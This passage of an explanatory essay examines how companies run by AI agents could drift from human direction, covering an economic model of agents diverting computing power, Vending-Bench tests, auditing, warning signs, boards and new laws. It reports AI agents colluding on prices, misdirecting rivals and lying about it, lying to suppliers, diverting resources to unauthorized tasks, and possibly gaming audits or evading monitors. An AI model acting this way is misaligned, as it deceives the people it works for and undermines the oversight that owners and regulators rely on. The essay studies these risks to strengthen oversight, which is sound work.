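The restraint can grow stronger overall as firms replace their human workers. Pinter compares two economies with the same amount of AI, one in which people do 65% of the tasks and one in which they do 55%. Wages provide less restraint in the second, but diversion falls from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6% because useful AI work is more rewarding. The gain could disappear if firms responded by installing more AI. The second economy is also still far from one in which firms have hardly any human staff.

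### When everyone shares the risk

The risk of a shared disaster weakens the restraint. Pinter assumes the disaster becomes more likely as total diversion grows. He cites the Hugging Face attack as a case of one firm's agents harming another firm. The disaster would reduce profits but not the agents' scores, since a coding agent gets credit for passing a test today even if the software earns nothing next year. So when agents elsewhere divert more, m falls and profit matters less to each agent, which leads it to divert more too. No single firm takes this into account, because each has too little effect on the total.

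If this feedback is strong enough, the same firms with the same agents can settle at two very different levels of diversion, depending on what the agents expect. In Pinter's illustration, a disaster destroys 99% of output. If agents expect 3% of capacity to go to unauthorized tasks, his formula gives a 14% chance of disaster. Profits are still worth pursuing, so the agents divert only 3%. If they expect 87%, disaster is almost certain and only about 2% of profits would survive on average, so they divert 87%. A third equilibrium, at 35%, is unstable because agents that expected slightly more diversion would divert more still.

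The outcome depends heavily on how much the agents value the score. If they valued it 20% more than in the illustration, only the bad outcome would remain. If they valued it 30% less, they would divert nothing, though their goals would still be misaligned.

Owners could verify the agents' work more closely, for example with hidden tests that make it harder to score well by cheating. In Pinter's model this reduces diversion, but it doesn't necessarily make people better off. Each owner chooses how much verification to buy assuming wages won't change. When all firms verify more, they produce more and compete for the same workers, so wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable and cancel part of the reduction in diversion. Owners would therefore buy slightly too much verification if there were no shared risk. But because verification also makes the disaster less likely, more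 of it could leave people better or worse off overall.

In the model, shifting a little money from AI capacity to verification helps because the agents divert less while useful output stays about the same. Firms tend to buy too much AI capacity, since each ignores its effect on wages and on the shared risk. In one of Pinter's examples, they would do best with 14% less. This result can reverse with two industries. For instance, more AI in device-making can make software relatively scarce and expensive, which draws the software agents back to useful work.

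Pinter judges all this by how much people can consume. An owner who also wants to stay in charge of her company has another reason to verify what its agents do.

Pinter asked AI models for parameter values to estimate how much diversion to expect. Four models from different developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each gave three assessments of an imaginary group of 10,000 software firms. Their central guesses imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. They also imply that there is only one equilibrium. Pinter points out that the low diversion mostly reflects the models' assumptions. In two of the 36 further scenarios the models supplied, the chance of a common loss was about 68% and 83%. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory, and AI models' guesses about how often AI agents misuse computing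 power are a poor substitute for measurements.

Stopping all diversion would still not have helped the rural hospitals. The owners in Pinter's model want only profit, so agents that abandoned the hospitals to earn more in the cities would not count as diverting anything.

### Shopkeepers that stop competing

Competition can't restrain firms whose agents agree not to compete. Andon Labs tests this in Vending-Bench Arena, a version of its vending-machine simulation in which several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

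In a test reported in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, according to Claude World. Futurism reports that the model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied having done so several simulated months later.

Some of these agreements collapse. In a July test, the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. The cut lowered Sol's margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64 and could win it most of the customers. Human cartels often break down for the same reason. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

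Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* suggests that agents are not steadily becoming less inclined to collude. Claude Fable 5, a newer model, was the only one to start price collusion when it competed in the Arena with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With only twelve runs each, some of that difference could be luck. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was more than twice as high. In a separate experiment, *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, AI sellers also proposed minimum prices to one another.

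Collusion weakens Alchian's argument because it widens profit margins, which lets wasteful firms survive. If a drink costs the seller $1.50, the seller can waste up to ten cents on it without losing money at a price of $1.60, and up to 65 cents at $2.15.

It isn't clear that competition favours honest agents either. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was praising his own company's model. According to the post, GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and performed worse in the simulation. Li and colleagues found no link between profit and misaligned emails, so a market that keeps the most profitable agents could end up with honest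 or dishonest ones.

### Who chooses the auditor

Profits don't show whether a firm is doing what its owners want, so someone has to examine how it operates. An outside auditor can do this, but one who depends on the firm for business may not report accurately.

The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported the truth risked losing a customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested a different arrangement with 473 factories. Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulates, when 59% actually did.

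For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. The reform combined several changes, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

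Illinois had a chance to apply this lesson in July 2026, when it became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits from 2028 for companies that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. The table compares its rules with those of the two systems in Gujarat.

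| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The AI developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A common fund | The AI developer |
| How much | Whatever the plant and auditor agree | A fixed fee, later with a bonus for accuracy | Whatever they agree, as long as it doesn't depend on the results |
| Who checks the auditor's work | Almost nobody | People who repeat some of the measurements | The audit rules require no repeat checks |

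The Illinois rules are closer to Gujarat's old system than to the experiment. They forbid the developer to pay more for a favourable report and bar either side from having a financial interest in the other. But a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire a different auditor next year, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

The auditor has a right to all the material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. For security, the developer may make the auditor read the material on site and forbid notes or copies. The public gets a redacted report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, $3 million is only 0.6% of a year's revenue.

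The audit checks whether a developer has followed the law's safety rules, including the developer's own published plan for preventing catastrophes. The law defines catastrophes as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, including those in which a model evades its developer's control. The plan must also address the risk that a model the company uses internally gets around its oversight. This makes the law relevant to AI developers that hand over more of their own research to AI, but it doesn't protect the customers of a bed company that uses another company's model.

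In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, and a voluntary White House accord later that month also provides for outside auditors. An embedded evaluator could ask questions while the work is going on instead of reading about it up to a year later. This is an advantage at a company where AI agents make more than a billion decisions a month.

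But evaluators who work with the same people for years may start to side with them, as Tirole's foremen did with their workers. Moving human evaluators between companies would help. So would having someone other than the company being evaluated choose and pay them, as in Gujarat. Evaluators also need the right to publish what they find, which METR had only in part when it studied AI research at Anthropic.

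### Auditing a company whose records AI writes

An auditor usually tests a company's records by comparing documents that different people produced for different reasons. If a storeman steals a bed, the delivery driver, the bookkeeper or the customer could expose him. In a company where AI agents write everything, the delivery note, repair log and invoice may all come from copies of one model working from the same notes, in which case their agreement proves very little. The five agents at Helios, the simulated service company, produced records that matched but left out the cause of the outage.

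The auditor can still compare these records with sources outside the company's control, such as bank statements, suppliers' invoices and the beds themselves. The easiest check on the bed company would be to phone the hospitals. Suppose the repair log records every rural hospital as having its beds back within two days, when 15% of them actually waited more than a week. An auditor who called 20 at random would have a 96% chance of reaching at least one that had waited. If only 1% had waited, the chance would be 18%, so a small sample is likely to catch widespread falsehoods but miss rare ones.

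An auditor might find from the computer system's log of commands that an AI agent never opened a file it claimed to have read, provided that the agents couldn't edit the log. The log would not show why the agent acted as it did. The auditor could question a preserved copy of the agent, but the copy might recognize the audit and tailor its answers.

No human could read all the records of a large AI-run company, so the auditor would need AI too. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose copies had taken part in the attack. An auditor should preferably use a model from another developer and test it by planting errors. If she adds 50 false entries to a copy of the records and the model finds 40, it probably misses about one in five errors of that type. It may do much worse on types of error that she didn't think to plant.

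Accurate records also do not establish that humans direct the company. The bed company's accounts might be correct, so it could pass an ordinary financial audit every year while drifting from human direction. To find the drift, an auditor would need a standard to compare the company against, such as a written promise from the founders that crews would reach every rural hospital within three days. She would also need to know which plans the AI managers had considered but left out of the directors' papers, and the managers may have kept no record of those plans.

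The Illinois law leaves the hiring of the auditor to the developer, which in an AI-run company could mean the AI managers. They could search every auditor's past reports to find the most lenient auditor, far more thoroughly than a factory owner in Gujarat could. The bed company's founders could prevent this by drawing the auditor at random from a list and paying her from an account the managers can't access.

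## Signs that an organization has left human direction

Even an auditor whom the AI managers can't choose or pay has to know what to look for. A useful sign must help the auditor tell drift from ordinary bad performance, since late repairs, for example, may only mean that spare parts are short. It also can't rest on reports by the AI managers under suspicion. And the owners must decide in advance what level will trigger each response, because directors who see one bad figure can easily find a reason to wait another quarter.

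Nobody has yet tested these candidate signs on a large AI-run organization. Some come from published proposals, and others are inferences from how drift could happen.

### Orders that hold

The most obvious candidate for a sign is how often people reverse the AI's decisions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for review that looks like control but gives the reviewer no practical power to judge independently. It proposes monitoring the quality of reversals and checking afterwards whether reviewers could have changed the outcome.

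If the directors of the hospital-bed company reversed 30 of 1,000 decisions last year and 5 of 1,000 this year, they may have stopped paying attention, or the AI may have improved. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an example of the second explanation. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff in sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Experienced users let the agent run without approving each step in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anyone who counted only approvals would have wrongly concluded that experienced users had stopped supervising.

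A high rate of reversals isn't necessarily reassuring either, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends also looking at the reasons for each correction and the time reviewers spent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests two better checks: having reviewers form their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation, and auditing a sample of the decisions they agreed with. If outside experts would have rejected 15% of the proposals and the directors rejected 0.5%, inattention is the more likely explanation.

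Whether a reversal lasts also matters, although this is an inference from the mechanisms of drift. The directors might send crews back to a rural hospital in March and find in June that it is waiting nine days again. A new shortage of crews could explain that, but the AI managers may also have produced the same result in another way, much as Seymour Cash cut Claudius's discounts and then approved more refunds. The directors should therefore ask the hospital how long it waits, and not just check that their instruction is still in the system. This sign fails if the AI managers let the directors reverse small decisions but never put the large ones to a vote.

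Ordering a change of goal that costs money is a harder test of human direction, but any conclusion from it is also an inference. The directors could order a fifth of the crews back to rural hospitals, accept the lost revenue, and count rural visits three months later. If visits have not risen, existing contracts with city hospitals might be an innocent reason for the delay.

OpenAI gave an order of this kind on 7 August 2026, when it restricted its most capable model, Astra, to more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by a further 59% in the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall, which implies that the total shrank by only about 2%. The restriction on Astra therefore held, but if OpenAI's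 leaders had wanted to slow research as a whole, the order would have failed even though nobody had broken a rule. Directors who use this test need to say beforehand which outcome should change. They also can't change the company's goals every quarter to test its managers. An AI that recognized the test might obey that one order and no other.

### Figures and payments that don't add up

A gap between internal reports and outside measurements comes closest to meeting the second requirement, because the outside measurements don't depend on the AI managers. Evidence of false reports in human hierarchies and among AI agents suggests looking for this gap. An auditor can measure it by phoning the rural hospitals and comparing their answers with the repair log. The gap may be innocent if the two sources define repair time differently, for instance if the log counts from when a technician accepts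 the job and the hospital counts from when the bed breaks.

Careless summaries can also produce a gap. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative. METR could find this only because it had information beyond the summary. The sign can fail if the AI managers learn which hospitals will get a call and serve those first. It also doesn't cover anything that outsiders don't measure.

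Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision and what share of major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI. They propose this for whole economies, but a single company could use a similar measure. An accountant could pick 50 payments from the bank statements and ask the people responsible what each was for before they consulted the AI. If they couldn't explain six, the unexplained share would be 12%, though new staff or a complicated tax arrangement might be the reason. The accountant could ask them to explain growth in the same way, such as a sudden doubling in the number of AI agents.

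This would probably expose an agent that was mining cryptocurrency. But it would have missed the bed company's drift, because everyone could explain the growth by pointing out that the city contracts paid more.

### What people still understand

A person who approves an AI agent's work has to follow its plan, progress and earlier actions at once, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current software isn't designed to support this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that he barely looks at raw code any more. The paper proposes testing whether the people responsible can still give the reasons for what they approve.

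Under one proposed scheme, an independent auditor chooses a piece of research and studies it without warning the people responsible. She then calls them to a meeting at short notice and questions them for perhaps ninety minutes. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer her questions. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to explain what they did and why, although nobody has to explain the inner workings of an AI model better than the rest of the industry can. If they fail, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until they have fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything.

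The number of audits needed depends on how common the failures are. If people don't understand a quarter of the work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they don't understand 5% of it, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits.

Failure can have innocent causes. The person who understood the work may have left, in which case Bodkin and colleagues would allow about two months for somebody else to learn it. Nerves or a foreign language can also make a competent person look ignorant. It is more worrying when people pass without understanding the work. They can cram for the meeting, and the bed company's directors could have fluently recited the reasons in their briefing papers. An exercise in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that a well-built argument can make people feel they understand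 before they do. Its remedy is a register of what the decision-makers don't understand. If a decision depends on one of those points, they must resolve it, find good grounds for relying on someone else, or not decide. An auditor could also ask the directors which alternatives they rejected and what would change their minds.

No AI company has yet tried comprehension audits, but Bodkin and colleagues measured something related in open-source AI projects, where anyone can see who reviews the code. Among regular contributors, another person continued to review about 80% of changes without detectable AI use. But by June 2026 reviewers were writing less than half as many comments per line on those changes as in early 2024, and for changes with detectable AI use the rate was down to 36% of the earlier level. Perhaps much of the new code was routine and needed less comment. Still, a manager who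 tracked only the number of reviews would have missed the drop in comments.

An organization that could not work for a week without its AI may have left human direction. This is an inference from Paul Christiano's argument that people who hand over all their work have nobody else to fall back on. The bed company could test itself by switching off its AI managers in one region and counting the urgent repairs its staff completed. OpenAI reports a possible early symptom of dependence. Several of its teams held sessions to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. The researchers presumably got help faster, but the people who used to give it now get less practice.

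Failing this test shows that the directors would find it hard to dismiss their AI managers if they needed to. It doesn't prove drift, since most companies would also struggle for a week without email. A company can also pass even if its goals have drifted, because staff who could run the firm themselves may not have noticed where the AI is taking it. A week is also too short to show whether staff can do work that comes up once a year.

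### Why most alarms would be false

If drift is rare, most of the alarms raised by even a good test will be false. If 100 of 10,000 AI-run organizations had drifted, a test that caught 80% of the drifted ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would flag 80 that had drifted and 495 that hadn't. Only about 14% of its alarms would be right. A regulator who closed every flagged organization would close about six sound ones for each one that had drifted.

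A second test with the same accuracy would flag 64 of the 80 and about 25 of the 495, if it were independent of the first. Of the 89 organizations that both tests flagged, 64, or 72%, would have drifted. But acting only when both tests flag an organization would miss 36 of the 100 drifted organizations instead of 20.

Tests are independent in this sense if they go wrong for different reasons. Two tests that rely on the AI managers' repair log will both mislead if the log is wrong. If the second test wrongly flagged half of the 495 sound organizations, only about 21% of the organizations flagged by both tests would really have left human direction. Calling the hospitals and questioning the directors would make a better pair, because a director's nervousness doesn't affect how long a hospital says it waited.

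How often an alarm is right depends heavily on the proportion of organizations that have drifted, which nobody knows. If 10% had drifted, a single alarm would be right 64% of the time. A sensible first response to an alarm is therefore another check or a limited restriction, not a shutdown. As an illustration, the bed company's owners might write down levels and responses like these.

| Sign | Level that counts as an alarm | First response |
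|---|---|---|
| Reversed decisions | One reversal in ten comes undone within 90 days | Outside experts decide 100 recent cases afresh |
| A costly order | The company makes less than 80% of the change by the agreed date | People take over crew assignments in one region |
| Reports and outside measurement | Hospitals report waits at least a day longer than the log | An outsider recalculates the figures from hospital records |
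| Unexplained spending | Nobody can explain 5% of sampled payments | The bank holds further payments to those recipients |
| Reasons for decisions | Nobody responsible can explain one major decision in ten | Those decisions wait until somebody can |
| A week without AI | Staff complete fewer than half of urgent repairs | The company trains more staff before it automates anything else |

Two alarms based on different evidence might then suspend all new contracts until people had investigated.

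### Measures without limits

Published work on measuring human control focuses on AI companies that automate their own research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of this automation and its effects. Several concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets.

One measure is a survey that staff would complete after each major decision, such as starting a large training run. Its questions are whether AI drew up the options people chose from, and whether people adopted the AI's recommendation without significant changes. The bed company's directors would have had to answer yes to both. Chan and colleagues warn that people may understate the AI's part to protect their reputations. Another measure is the share of AI-produced work that turns out to have defects, grouped by how closely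 people reviewed it. Companies could also keep a list of the actions AI may take without human approval.

Some of these measures make others easier to interpret. Anthropic's automated monitor blocked a very small share of agent decisions in August 2026, about 20,000 by Mint's figures, which could mean the agents behave well or the monitor misses a lot. Chan and colleagues suggest instructing an AI to sabotage research in a controlled experiment and counting how often the company's monitoring catches it. If every block in August was justified, the agents attempted about 25,000 bad actions that month if the monitor catches 80% of them, or about 100,000 if it catches 20%.

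Chan and colleagues set no level at which a company should stop or slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish some similar figures, including Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, but according to Bodkin and colleagues neither has said what value would trigger a limit. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, adds that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

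The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* comes closer to meeting the third requirement. It uses a warning method from intelligence work, in which an organization agrees on its responses before a threshold is crossed. But its seven proposed indicators include scheming, manipulation and deception by AI systems, and the bed company could drift from human direction without any of these.

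### Slow drift

The bed company's rural wait rose from two days to nine over three years, or about 13% a quarter. An alarm set to sound when the wait grew by 20% in a quarter would never have gone off, but one set at three days, 50% above the original wait, would have gone off within the first year. The directors therefore need to compare each figure with a fixed starting point as well as with the previous quarter.

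*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) warns that routine variation in how an organization operates can gradually make its safeguards less accurate and less independent, and that delays can make a sound intervention useless. For example, a reviewer who once spent ten minutes on a case may now spend two, or an engineer may make a monitor less sensitive because its false alarms annoy people. Planting the same errors every quarter would show whether reviewers and monitors still catch as many, as long as the AI managers don't know which errors to expect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues for tracking armed forces over long periods, because small losses of human control might go unnoticed until commanders have already given up their authority.

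Comparisons with other companies are less helpful, because a whole industry can move together. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports a survey in which the share of organizations requiring human review before high-risk AI actions fell from 40% to 25% in six months. The survey comes from JumpCloud, a software company with a commercial interest in the subject, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But if the trend is real, a company that dropped human review this year could truthfully tell its directors that it was following normal practice.

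Changes in the directors' expectations are the hardest to detect. By the end of the second year, the rural wait is more than five days, and a director who joins then will probably think five days is normal. Someone should therefore put the founders' figure next to the current one and ask the directors to vote on the difference.

A vote to accept today's figure is weaker evidence of consent if two years of reading the AI managers' papers have shaped what the directors find acceptable. One check is to show the same two figures to people who never read those papers, such as the founders or the staff of the rural hospitals. If they are appalled and the directors are not, the directors should find out why before they vote.

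## Human boards, executives and reserved decisions

The hospital-bed company's directors have come to accept a nine-day wait, but they still have every legal power they had when the company opened. Companies have boards because the owners are usually too numerous or too busy to run the business. The owners elect directors, who appoint the chief executive, approve strategy and large spending, and check what the managers do with the money. A human board might go on doing this in an AI-run company if the law or the company's rules set out reserved decisions, which only a human may make.

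### What reaches the boardroom

A board can end up with only nominal authority even when every manager is human. Most directors have other jobs and meet only a few times a year, and the managers write the papers the directors read.

The board of Enron, an American energy company, looked better qualified than most. A former dean of Stanford's business school, who had taught accounting, chaired its audit committee. In 1999 the directors twice allowed the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, to run private partnerships that did business with Enron, which put him on both sides of the deals. They told two senior managers to review each deal. But the review checklist had a question on whether any outsider had advised Enron that the deal was unfair, and staff could truthfully answer no if they had never consulted one. The partnerships helped Enron hide its losses. Fastow made at least $30 million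 from them, and the directors did not ask how much he was earning until October 2001. Enron went bankrupt that December.

Enron's directors told Senate investigators that managers and auditors had misled them. The investigators agreed that this sometimes happened, but they also listed more than a dozen warnings the board could have acted on. In February 1999, for example, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, told the audit committee that the company's accounting was high-risk. Enron's managers committed fraud, but AI managers could leave a board just as badly informed without lying.

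American law requires directors to monitor their companies. The duty comes from a 1996 decision in Delaware, where most large American companies are registered. The case concerned Caremark, a health care company that had paid doctors for referring patients, and the judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that important information reaches them. Delaware's Supreme Court later ruled that directors are liable only if they never set up a reporting system or knowingly failed to oversee it. That is hard to prove, but in 2019 the court let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose board had no regular process for discussing food safety. Three people had died in 2015 after eating the company's contaminated ice cream.

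In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of duty to AI agents that staff use without permission. They argue that directors ought to know about the harm such agents may do, even if they don't know that staff are using them.

The bed company's directors would probably win such a case. They had a reporting system, since they received papers every quarter, and neglecting rural hospitals broke no law. Delaware's courts are also reluctant to punish directors for misjudging a business risk, and in 2009 one dismissed such a claim against Citigroup's directors over its mortgage losses. The duty would protect human direction better if courts asked who had written the reports, because a board that hears only from the AI managers arguably has no system for monitoring them.

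### A human name on the paper

Company law already keeps AI off most boards. Delaware and Germany require every director to be a human being, and Britain requires at least one. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. In law the program was at most an observer, but the managing partner later said that the firm had agreed not to make investments that VITAL didn't support. The program could therefore block the human directors' decisions without legally holding a seat. The law could also add a human to the memberless companies that Shawn Bayern describes without giving that person anything to decide.

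A person's signature on a decision is even weaker evidence of human direction than a person's seat on the board. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the American mortgage company GMAC, testified in 2009 and 2010 that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. Many of them stated that he had personal knowledge of the facts, which he didn't. Working 160 hours a month, he would have had less than a minute for each.

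A conscientious board would also have too little time to review most decisions. Suppose the bed company's AI managers make 10,000 decisions a day. A board that works eight hours a day and spends ten minutes on each decision would settle 48, or 0.48%. Settling them all would take 209 boards working every day. Checking a sample wouldn't help much. If 100 of the 10,000 decisions were harmful and the directors picked 48 at random, they would have only a 38% chance of picking any harmful ones.

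### How far reviewers defer to a machine

Even reviewers who have enough time tend to follow a computer's advice too readily, a habit called automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

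Training people to use AI doesn't seem to stop them from relying on its mistaken advice. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from a language model. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received only correct advice.

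Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so some of the difference comes from the benefit of right advice. An older experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) included people who had no advice. Students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that usually pointed out problems. When the aid missed a problem, the students using it noticed 59% of the time, while students without an aid noticed 97% of the time. The bed company's directors likewise missed a problem that wasn't pointed out to them. Their papers contained nothing false about the rural hospitals, but gave them no reason to look into them.

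People do not always defer to software. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations, then drifted back to their old habits. But those judges handled such cases all the time and had firm views about them, whereas directors who meet quarterly may have no habits to return to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the software's design and whether people have to answer for the result, so companies and lawmakers can act to reduce it.

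### What existing rules reserve

Lawmakers have gone furthest in requiring human involvement in decisions to fire people. In an OECD survey cited in ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026), 90% of the American managers polled said they had at least one automated tool for managing workers. On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect in July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies mainly on one, a human must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use the system's output if that person can't confirm it or finds it misleading. The employer must also give the employee a written notice with the contact details of a person who can explain more.

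The law's weakness is that the reviewer may corroborate a decision with the same data the system used. In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, software flags an employee for chronic absence, and a human reviewer checks her file and finds that she is on protected leave. A reviewer who looked only at the timecards would confirm the mistake.

The penalty is also small, at $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $30 of a manager's time, skipping it saves money as long as the chance of a penalty is below 6%, although a court can add punitive damages and legal fees. And the law doesn't cover the dismissal of AI managers, which is the kind of dismissal that matters most for human direction in a company with few human employees.

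Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of decision but reserves almost none of them for humans. The official text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, though the case of the doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness may not be enough. The article requires a human decision every time for only one use, which is identifying people from a distance, for example by their face. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but governments can waive this requirement for police and border guards.

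The high-risk list includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring and border control. It also covers decisions to dismiss workers, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The only pricing systems on the list are those for life and health insurance, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). If the bed company operated in Europe, Article 14 would apply to an agent that recommended which repair technician to dismiss, but probably not to the agents that abandoned the rural hospitals. The EU has postponed these duties, which according to Legal 500 now apply from December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

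President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments, which Trump called "self-policing". Each company promises internal controls to monitor its models and keep them from hacking other systems, a team that checks whether the controls work, and an outside auditor. It also promises an independent board committee that will receive reports from the team and the auditor and ensure that the problems they find are fixed.

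The committee would hear from people other than the managers who build the models, which is an advantage over the bed company's board. But Enron's audit committee also heard from an outside auditor, and it didn't act on a warning it heard. The accord doesn't require a company to wait for the committee's approval before it trains, changes or releases a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or method of testing. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, but only to "aim" for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

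No law reserves decisions about a company's goals or large purchases specifically for humans, so owners have to write those rules themselves. Skyfall AI's Steve, for example, lets an owner set the amount above which a refund needs her approval.

### Three objections

Critics of reserved decisions argue that the AI will frame the choice, that competitors without the rule will move faster, and that the human won't have the skill to judge. These objections are stronger for some decisions than for others.

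| Reserved decision | Can the AI frame the choice? | Does waiting for a human cost much? | Can a human judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and charter | Yes, by drafting all the options | Very little, because the question seldom comes up | Yes, since it mostly concerns what the owners want |
| Large spending | Yes, or it can split one purchase into several small ones | Sometimes, if a seller won't wait | Partly, with outside advice on the price |
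| Hiring and firing | Yes, by choosing which records the reviewer sees | Little for one person, more for thousands | Usually, if the reviewer talks to the person |
| Changes to the AI | Yes, by summarizing its own test results | A lot, if rivals update their systems every week | Rarely, without outside specialists |
| Shutdown | Yes, by stressing what the company would lose | Nothing until someone uses it, then a great deal | Whether to stop, yes; how to do it safely, only with practice |

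Framing is a problem in all five rows. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a person can remain responsible for a final decision while the system redirects her attention and changes how confident she feels. Directors who use AI to write their own questions may still be influenced. In an experiment described in the International AI Safety Report, a chatbot that helped people write also shifted their opinions towards its own.

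The easiest remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. This reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). The bed company's directors could each write down what they wanted for rural hospitals before opening the papers. Asking the AI to explain itself is less reliable. Explanations can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out from scratch.

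Independent advisers can suggest options the AI left out, provided they have their own sources of information and don't depend on the managers for work. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned $52 million from the company in 2000, about half of it for non-audit work. An adviser to the bed company's board should answer only to the directors and visit a few rural hospitals before reading anything the AI managers wrote.

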